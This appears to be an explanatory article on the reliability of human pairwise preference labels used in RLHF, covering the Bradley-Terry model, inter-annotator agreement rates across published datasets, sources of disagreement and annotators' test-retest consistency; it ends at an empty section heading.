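# Quality problems in crowdsourced pairwise preference labels

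## How a pairwise preference label is collected and used

A pairwise preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person chose. Chatbot developers collect many such labels because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these labels to train a reward model, a separate neural network that models human judgments by giving any answer a score. They then train the AI system to produce answers that score well. The people who choose between answers are called annotators, and those who take the work by the task through an online platform are called crowdworkers.

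*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented an influential early version of the method, in which contractors compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Two papers from 2022 then extended it to general assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues) described OpenAI's InstructGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) described Anthropic's early work.

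### One comparison from start to finish

Collecting a preference label starts with a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues took many of their prompts from text that customers had typed into a trial page for OpenAI's models, using at most 200 per customer, and asked annotators to write others. An annotator who reads someone else's prompt has to guess what that person wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may be wrong. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with the model about whatever they liked and judge its replies as they went. Annotators who write their own prompts know what they intended, but they may favor replies that flatter that intention, which Lambert mentions as an open research question in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF.

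In *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Answer B is a vague remark about light, the atmosphere and "stuff". The two answers may come from different models or from the same one, since a model picks its words with some randomness and seldom writes the same answer twice. Developers prefer to collect labels on answers from the model they are about to train, or a close relative, because models write differently and labels on one model's output transfer less well to another.

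The annotator reads two replies and picks one. In Bai and colleagues' interface, the conversation then continues from the chosen reply, and a typical conversation yields about four comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per prompt by asking annotators to rank four to nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each one produced 6 to 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled them into the data as separate items, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together. A count of labels can therefore overstate how much human judgment a dataset contains.

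In many interfaces, annotators also rate how strongly they prefer the winner. Bai and colleagues used a scale that Lambert describes as having eight points, with no midpoint for a tie. They dropped comparisons at the weakest strength and treated the rest alike. Christiano and colleagues let annotators mark two clips "equally good", which counted as half a vote for each, or "unable to compare", which removed the pair from the data. For Llama 2, Meta used the strength rating to require a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was strong, but Lambert reports that Llama 3 dropped this after the gains diminished.

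The stored record is usually a row with the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. It doesn't show whether the annotator was confident or found the two answers nearly equal. Often only one annotator labels a comparison. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons, and gave each annotator a shared pool of questions, 10–20% of the work, for calibration.

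### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, almost every project relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption that dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score s, and the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% probability that A is preferred. If A scores 1 point higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because only the difference between them matters. The same is true of Elo ratings in chess, and by Bai and colleagues' conversion, a gap of 1 point equals about 174 Elo points.

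The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which for each label is

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is small when the network already gave the chosen answer the higher score, and large when it did not.

| Score gap (A above B) | Predicted share choosing A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
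|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, when A's score is 1 point above B's, a label for B moves the scores 2.7 times as much as a label for A. When the gap is 3 points, it moves them about twenty times as much. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the opposing effects cancel at a gap of almost exactly 1. Some disagreement is therefore useful, because the split among annotators determines the distance between the scores.

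This fails when the split has another cause, such as carelessness. Christiano and colleagues allowed for that by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, however obvious the pair. Under that assumption, a gap of 1 gives a 71% chance that the annotator picks the higher-scored option, instead of 73%, and the chance never exceeds 95%, however wide the gap. Bai and colleagues did not include random answers in their formula, yet a reward model trained only on their helpfulness labels predicted choices about as reliably as its score gaps implied. Because those choices were made by crowdworkers, a reward model can predict them well and still reproduce the crowdworkers' mistakes.

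In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert raises a more basic objection to the single score. Economists can justify one number per option only if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, including consistency across choices, and Lambert argues that essentially none of these hold in RLHF. Preferences shift while people label, depend on how the interface frames the question, and combine tone, accuracy and length into one judgment. Lambert still defends the Bradley-Terry model as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and it remains in use because it worked in early RLHF.

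In the last step, the AI system writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the system close to its starting point, partly to stop it from producing text unlike the reward model's training data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, omits the later steps. This method still learns from the same labels, so it is open to the same faults.

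### Why comparisons, and who makes them

A mark out of ten would carry more information than a choice between two answers, but marks are hard to give consistently. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that someone judging a single item has no reference point, whereas in a comparison each item provides one for the other. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning. A comparison doesn't record absolute quality, however, so one answer can be preferred even when both are wrong.

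The early crowds of preference labellers were small. When Bai and colleagues looked for crowdworkers to keep on, they found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Most of their labels came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers were faster, and the rest came through the freelancing site Upwork, where hourly pay made it easier to encourage careful work. They selected workers by the quality of their writing in the chats, not the quality of their choices. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, after a screening test.

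Lambert says that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models, and that a smaller contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000. Such a contract may run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the workers include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows one such worker, a former journalist who found work through the data company Mercor. Nobody told her whose AI she was training on her first project or for what purpose, and the project ended within days. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

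Other annotators are unpaid. Visitors to Arena, a public comparison site, send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. OpenAI has at times shown ChatGPT users two replies and asked which they prefer. Companies may train models on these votes or use them only to compare models.

### Three things that can be wrong with a label

Suppose the record for the blue sky lists B as the winner. The annotator may have meant A and clicked the wrong button. Such random errors affect both answers equally and cancel out over many labels. They narrow the measured gap between A and B but don't reverse their order as long as most labels are right.

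The annotator may also have chosen B for a reason that has little to do with its quality. Lambert lists several such biases, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, flattery, and answers that open well. These biases produce systematic error. If most annotators share a bias, collecting more labels repeats the error, and the reward model learns to score length or flattery as if it were quality.

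The remaining possibility is that the annotator had no preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research. Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Respondents who have no opinion still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotator who must rate a routine greeting is in much the same position, and the interface records an answer whether or not they have a preference.

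A non-attitude, a response with no real preference behind it, is hard to tell from random error in the data, since both push the split towards 50:50. More labels will bring out a real preference obscured by random error, but they can't do this for a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving non-attitudes out or giving them less weight. They also describe an intermediate case, in which people form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations are in view. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible.

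Annotators can also split evenly without anyone making a mistake. Half may prefer brevity and the other half detail. Or they may interpret the instructions differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. In that case, the remedy is a clearer question.

The existence of non-attitudes in preference data is more certain than their frequency. Much of the classic evidence concerns opinions on public affairs. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, and that preferences are likely to be stable where one answer is clearly better. The problem should be worst for trivial prompts and contested questions of value.

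### What human labels are still for in 2026

Two cheaper signals now supplement human labels. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer and supply the reward. Elsewhere, a large language model, called an LLM judge, can produce the labels by choosing between answers in place of a person. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled comparison costs about $1.30, compared with one to two cents for a synthetic one, including the conversation itself.

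Developers still use human labelers for tasks that have no reliable checker. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) say in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that this includes many realistic language tasks. Lambert's examples are judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes human feedback as still central to training, alongside synthetic data that developers generate from written specifications of how a model should behave. These descriptions are informed but not backed by measurements, and Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

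Human choices are also used to test models and to check LLM judges. Banerjee and colleagues labelled 50 comparisons per task themselves to see whether their judge agreed with people. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on AI data companies, describes demand shifting from simple labels towards tasks, simulated environments and automatic verifiers. 凤凰网 reports that some of Mercor's professionals write an ideal answer and then a detailed list of criteria for it.

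Little of this data is public. Lambert knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose developers have released all their human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and default contracts with labelling companies often forbid release. Most major RLHF papers also omit annotator agreement rates from their methods sections, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

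Outside researchers therefore reuse a few datasets. Banerjee and colleagues used four: 64,832 summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness set, the Stanford Human Preferences set (drawn from existing Reddit data), and Nvidia's more recent HelpSteer3. The summary comparisons date from 2020 and the Anthropic set from 2022, so their annotators judged much weaker models than today's. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate when both answers in a pair scored highly, and suggested that better answers may be harder to tell apart. Today's annotators probably see more such pairs, but they may also be more expert than the crowdworkers of 2022. Outsiders cannot tell which change matters more without the industrial data.

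## How often annotators agree with one another

Two annotators who judge the same pair of answers often choose differently. In the best-known datasets, they picked the same answer in roughly 56 to 77% of comparisons, while random choices would match in 50%. Some of the disagreement is labeling error, but the agreement rate alone can't show how much. Many of the disagreements that researchers have examined look more like differences in taste or in how people understood the task, although developers often treat disagreement in general as error.

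### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. Chance-corrected agreement removes the matches that guessing would produce. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each answer position wins half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate, minus 1. An agreement rate of 63% gives a kappa of 0.26, and 77% gives 0.54.

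The shortcut fails when almost all judgments fall on one side. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels but had a kappa of only 0.067, because nearly every item was labeled "correct". Two people who each mark 96% of items correct at random will agree on about 92% of them. Preference labels are usually much better balanced, since neither position on the screen has a built-in advantage. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that the second answer won 41.6% of comparisons in their Nvidia dataset and the first won 36.5%, with no overall winner in the rest.

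In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) advise against relying on the raw agreement rate. They recommend Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa for several annotators who all see every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when some annotators see only some of the items. The early RLHF papers give their main figures as raw rates, so comparing them with newer work requires converting the figures.

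### The main figures

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues report that their hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). These ranges overlap, so the labelers matched a researcher about as well as another researcher did. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data.

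For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. They also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without a screening test, to see whether the model pleased people who had not produced its training data. These labelers agreed with each other slightly more often, at 77.3%. Bai and colleagues measured about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers and called it poor.

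In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people through the research platform Prolific to judge pairs from the Anthropic dataset. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time.

Agreement has not been much higher among more qualified annotators. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, three annotators chose between answers in the same conversations. One pair of annotators agreed on 49.1% of choices, which is no better than chance, and the highest agreement between any two was 62.6%.

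| Source | Between whom | Agreement rate | Kappa if choices are balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers and researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labelers | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened labelers | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 |
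| Wu | New participants and Anthropic's labels | 56.1% | 0.12 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Experts | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| *AttuneBench* | Three annotators, average | 57.6% | 0.15 |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Agreement depends heavily on how difficult the pairs are. In a single project, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same model, while the easiest set a model's summary against one by the person who wrote the Reddit post. The headline figure of 77% comes only from pairs of summaries by one small model, because the researchers had labelled more of those. They estimated agreement across the whole training set at 73%.

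The developers deliberately gave the experts hard pairs of research reports to compare. They removed reports with obvious faults and kept the two best for each query, reasoning that a pair with an obvious winner teaches a model little. Anthropic's 63% agreement figure comes from about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspected that these were atypical, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

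Ties also affect measured agreement. Stiennon and colleagues left out any comparison on which either person was indifferent. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, let annotators answer "none". Two annotators agreed on 59% of pairs when only identical responses counted, and on 81% when a "none" from either person also counted as agreement.

Some projects select annotators who agree with the researchers before measuring agreement. Stiennon and colleagues showed new labelers which summary the researchers had chosen and why, kept those who agreed often enough and worked fast enough, and later dismissed the weakest. OpenAI also preferred InstructGPT applicants who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. Anthropic did not train or screen annotators in these ways, so part of the gap between 77% and 63% is due to hiring and training.

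The highest published figures come from datasets whose developers removed disagreement before measuring. Nvidia's annotators use a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Nvidia reports a weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of their distance, so a disagreement between −3 and +3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and +1. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, this kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. Keeping only the three most similar labels for each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even those differed widely, raised it to 0.843. Removing pairs with no overall winner raised it to 0.878.

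If four annotators give −3, 2, 2 and 3, the rule discards the −3, and the remaining labels all favor the same answer even though one person strongly preferred the other. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) followed a similar procedure in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with more than 6,400 annotators and 40,476 pairs, and reached a kappa of 0.890. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering, but give no figure for the raw labels. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), where annotators rated answers one at a time, the kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after filtering and human review. Filtering that raises the kappa may not improve a reward model.

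### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that every comparison has one right answer. One person finds it with probability a and another with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. With only two options, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If one of them is a researcher who is always right, then b = 1 and the agreement rate equals the other person's accuracy. Anthropic's 63% agreement rate would then mean crowdworkers were right 63% of the time. If researchers and crowdworkers were equally accurate, 63% agreement would mean each was right about 75% of the time, because 0.755 × 0.755 + 0.245 × 0.245 = 0.63. The share of wrong labels is 37% in the first case and about 25% in the second, and we can't tell from the agreement rate which is closer to the truth.

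Wu's 56.1% agreement is just as ambiguous. The formula implies that the new participants were right about 73% of the time if the Anthropic labels are right 63% of the time, but only about 62% of the time if the labels are right 75% of the time. The new participants may therefore have been either more or less accurate than the original crowdworkers.

Stiennon and colleagues found that, on comparisons with enough labels, a single labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the majority should have agreed with them about 81% of the time. If labelers and researchers were each right 83% of the time, the majority would be right on 92% of pairs but would agree with the researchers on only 78%, because the researchers would also make mistakes. The observed 77% is closer to the second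 prediction, so the researchers probably made mistakes too.

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard, and it overestimates accuracy if they aren't. Suppose half the pairs are obvious and annotators guess at random on the other half. Two annotators will agree on 75% of the pairs, and each will be right on 75%, but the formula would put their accuracy at 85%. Taking a majority of three would not help, because the majority would still be right on only half of the guessed pairs. The gain from 72% to 77% shows that not all the disagreements in Stiennon and colleagues' study were of this kind.

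Treating agreement as a sign of accuracy also assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent. High agreement rules out a lot of random error, but not systematic error. Two annotators who always pick the longer answer will agree every time, even when it is worse, and so may two who ask the same AI system. Kraus and Kroll give an example from older research, in which a UCLA team sorted television programmes by violence. The team worked hard to make its coders agree, and they did, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

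The agreement rate can understate the highest accuracy a model can achieve when each label combines several annotators' choices, though developers sometimes treat it as a ceiling. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls the 71.4% agreement rate among its experts a practical upper bound and concludes that its own system, which predicted 65.7% of the labels, had closed most of the gap. Each label in that dataset is the majority choice of three experts. If their mistakes were independent and the pairs equally hard, each expert would be right about 83% of the time and the majority about 92%, so a perfect model would match about 92% of the labels. The ceiling would be as low as 71.4% if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the others. The true ceiling probably lies between these figures, which leaves more room for improvement than the paper suggests.

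Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from the crowdworkers' labels. A model trained on many people's choices can average out some of their random errors.

### Whether disagreement is error

The calculation would give the same numbers even if nobody made a mistake. If 83% of people prefer one answer in every pair and 17% prefer the other, two people chosen at random will agree 72% of the time, even though every label accurately records what someone preferred.

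Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, treated agreement of 60 to 70% as a sign that datasets contain incorrect and ambiguous labels. They trained ten reward models on the Anthropic data and found that, for about a quarter of the training pairs, the models gave the rejected answer a higher score on average. Some of those labels look wrong. For a prompt about how to study efficiently, the chosen answer was "That's a tough one", and the rejected one was a paragraph of sensible advice. But reward models that have learned the majority's preferences will also favor the rejected answer when an annotator has unusual tastes, so this share does not measure how many labels are wrong.

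In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements between annotators. They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been public only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

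The researchers examined 100 random pairs from each dataset on which annotators' preferences diverged, and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they could apply the list consistently, and reached a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair can have several causes, so the shares of pairs with each cause add up to more than 100%.

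| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
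| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Differences in length were the most common cause of disagreement. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators split over which answer was better. Other disagreements came from underspecified prompts, such as one that asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person and the other imitated its command line, and both are reasonable readings of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from factors such as underspecified tasks and response style, and that treating them as simple noise is a mistake.

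The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The samples are small, so a share of 14% represents between 7 and 14 pairs. The "errors" class covers faults in the answers, which some annotators miss or mind less than others, and the list has no category for careless clicks. A random choice between a long and a short answer could look like a preference for brevity, so the reported shares may include some carelessness. However, many of the splits were strong disagreements. In 74 of 500 MultiPref test pairs, at least one annotator found the first answer significantly better and another found the second significantly better.

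Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can distinguish pairs on which annotators agreed from pairs on which they diverged. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed and 80% when they diverged. This is not surprising, because majority labels don't record disagreement. Training on all the individual labels lowered the averages to 67% and 66%, but still didn't separate the two kinds of pair. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score.

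*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a dataset of safety judgments, DICES, in which demographic factors predicted annotators' disagreement, so it was not purely random. The paper attributes the disagreement among its own mental-health experts to their different professional frameworks and norms. In *AttuneBench*, the two annotators who agreed least were a woman aged 18–24 with anxiety and a man aged 25–34 without any diagnosis, but three people are too few to show that these differences were the reason. The experts who judged research reports agreed more on law (a kappa of 0.50) than on the arts (0.35), which would make sense if judgments about the arts depend more on taste and less on facts.

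*Hidden Consensus* (2026) traces the idea that disagreement can carry information to language research that predates chatbots, which attributed disagreement to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that much of this work questions only whether combining labels recovers a true signal and does not address non-attitudes.

### The same pairs in a different format

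If disagreement came from the pairs themselves, people should disagree on the same pairs however the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this on 720 pairs from the Anthropic dataset, half from its helpfulness set and half from its harmlessness set. Their 33 annotators were students on a graduate computer science course. They received an hour of training and deliberately general instructions to judge "quality". Each student rated single answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same answers in pairs. Two students judged each item.

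The two formats gave similar levels of agreement. Two students agreed on 54% of pairs (kappa 0.38) when the researchers derived preferences from single ratings, and on 59% (kappa 0.40) when the students compared the answers directly. Because "none" was a third option, chance agreement is about 36%, so these rates show more agreement than the same rates would with only two options. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are easier or less ambiguous than ratings, although this is a common reason for collecting comparisons.

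The labels changed more than the agreement did. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, about as often as two students' direct choices matched each other. Some of this mismatch may be unrelated to the format, since people also contradict themselves when they see an identical question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated the same comparisons after three days and picked the same side 68% of the time.

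The pairs people disagreed on also differed between formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students' scores were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. That conclusion may be too strong, because with only two annotators per item, a large gap can easily appear once by chance and not recur, so the overlap would be low even if some pairs were always harder. The results still show that a pair's disagreement in one format does not reliably predict its disagreement in another.

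### What developers ask annotators to supply

A label can be wrong only relative to a standard, and RLHF projects use different standards. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne distinguishes three roles an annotator can have.

Under the *extension* model, annotators try to choose as the developers would. A label is wrong if the developers would have chosen the other answer, so an annotator with unusual but sincere tastes produces errors. The developers can check labels against their own gold labels. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences".

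Under the *evidence* model, annotators tell developers something the developers don't already know. If this is a fact, such as whether an answer is true, a label is wrong when it gets the fact wrong. Agreement is then a reasonable check, because people tracking the same fact should agree. But annotators may instead provide evidence of what a community prefers, and a label is then wrong only if it misreports the annotator's view. Coyne advises against using agreement to validate this kind of data at all, because a divided community should produce divided labels.

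Under the *authority* model, annotators decide how the system should behave. Their authority comes from being a representative sample of the public, so developers can't overrule a choice just because they disagree with it. Agreement doesn't measure label quality under this model either, although a careless click is still a mistake.

Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 dataset under the evidence model, because Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". The crowdworkers agreed with researchers 63% of the time, which would be a serious failure under the extension model. If the aim was to learn what people like, that rate could simply mean that a typical pair divides people 75 to 25.

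Few projects tell annotators which role they have. OpenAI asked its labelers to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment. Coyne suggests that unclear instructions like these may partly explain why agreement is so often low. Consistent with this, the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with each other on 65 to 80% of comparisons when they worked separately, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% when they discussed them. Discussion can settle what the question means and reveal missed details, but it can also lead people to give way to a colleague, and the figure doesn't separate these effects.

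Coyne recommends dividing the judgment into parts and deciding how to use the labels for each. Developers could then check annotators' verdicts on factual accuracy against gold labels, and keep disagreements about tone or length as a record of what different people want.

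## Whether an annotator's own choices are stable

People often change their judgment when they see the same item again. In a small retest of choices between AI answers, published in October 2026, annotators chose the same answer as before in 68% of comparisons. In two studies of other labelling tasks, people repeated about 74% of their labels after two weeks or more. Because individual annotators are inconsistent, some disagreement between them would remain even if they all had the same preferences.

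### Stability, agreement and correctness

Test-retest consistency is how often the same annotator gives the same judgment on the same item at a later time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses Krippendorff's term for this, stability. Krippendorff distinguished it from reproducibility, which is whether different people give the same label, and from accuracy, which is whether labels match a given standard. Low stability harms reproducibility and accuracy, but labels can be stable without being reproducible or accurate. For example, an annotator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly stable but will often be wrong.

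An unstable choice isn't always a mistake either. Someone who finds two answers equally good may pick A on Monday and B on Thursday.

Suppose an annotator picks A with probability p each time they see a pair, and doesn't remember the earlier choice. Then

P(same choice twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

An annotator who picks A 90% of the time will repeat their choice 82% of the time. The repeat rate falls to 68% for an annotator who picks A 80% of the time, and to 50% for one with no preference. An annotator can therefore have a clear preference and still have a consistency rate well below 100%.

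Instability also adds to disagreement between people. If a second annotator picks A with probability q, then

P(the two disagree) = average chance that each disagrees with themselves + (p − q)²

If one annotator chooses response A over response B with probability p = 0.8 and another does so with probability q = 0.6, they contradict themselves on a repeated comparison 32% and 48% of the time, an average of 40%. They contradict each other 44% of the time, so only 4 percentage points of that disagreement come from a lasting difference in what they prefer.

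### Repeating the same judgment later

The retest of pairwise choices comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of whether people like answers that draw on an assistant's memory of them. Participants saw two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details and one without, and rated them on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

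Annotators preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 pairs (68%). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first rated the answer "much better", and 59% (17 of 29) when they had first rated it "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use, and tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and probably more because only ten people took part. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. The scale also had a midpoint, so in some of the 24 mismatches people may have moved to "about the same" rather than switched sides. If all 24 were reversals and all pairs were alike, the formula would imply that annotators typically had an 80% chance of choosing one answer and a 20% chance of choosing the other. Routine labelling may be less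 stable, because the researchers had picked pairs with large differences between the answers and people were judging replies to their own questions.

Other labelling tasks give similar figures. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked bilingual crowdworkers to label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again at least two weeks later. Half of the repeats were in the other language, but annotators were no less consistent on those. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) gave 16 crowdworkers 50 items from each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The most consistent worker repeated 81.5% of their labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%. The researchers chose items that had divided earlier annotators,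 so the rates would probably be higher for ordinary items.

| Source | Judgment | Interval | Same person twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Better of two answers | 3 days | 68.0% | No figure: each person judged their own questions |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, hate speech | Hateful or not | 2 weeks or more | 74.5% | 64.2% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, four tasks | Two or three categories | 2 weeks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

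In the hate-speech study, pairs of annotators disagreed on 35.8% of labels, and individual annotators contradicted themselves on 25.5%. By the formula above, annotators' inconsistency with themselves accounts for about 70% of the disagreement between them. In the four-task study, the share is about 77%. Both estimates may be low, since people who remember their first answer look more stable than they are. Neither study concerns AI answers, so the share for preference labels could be quite different. Still, a disagreement between two annotators is weak evidence that their tastes differ unless each would make the same choice again.

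Researchers seldom check whether annotators give the same answer when they see an item again. In the main archive of language-processing research, Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers out of more than 80,000 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Among the papers that made the timing clear, most had repeated the items within a single session, when annotators could still remember their answers. Two earlier studies had found that consistency falls as the interval grows, so Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks before repeating items in their own study.

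The same paper suggests considering the two kinds of agreement together. If annotators are stable but disagree with one another, they probably hold different views. If they are also unstable, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. The idea is sensible, but the first test did not support it. Two researchers categorized items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these categories did not predict either kind of agreement. The researchers also had trouble agreeing on the categories, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

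### Repeated scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

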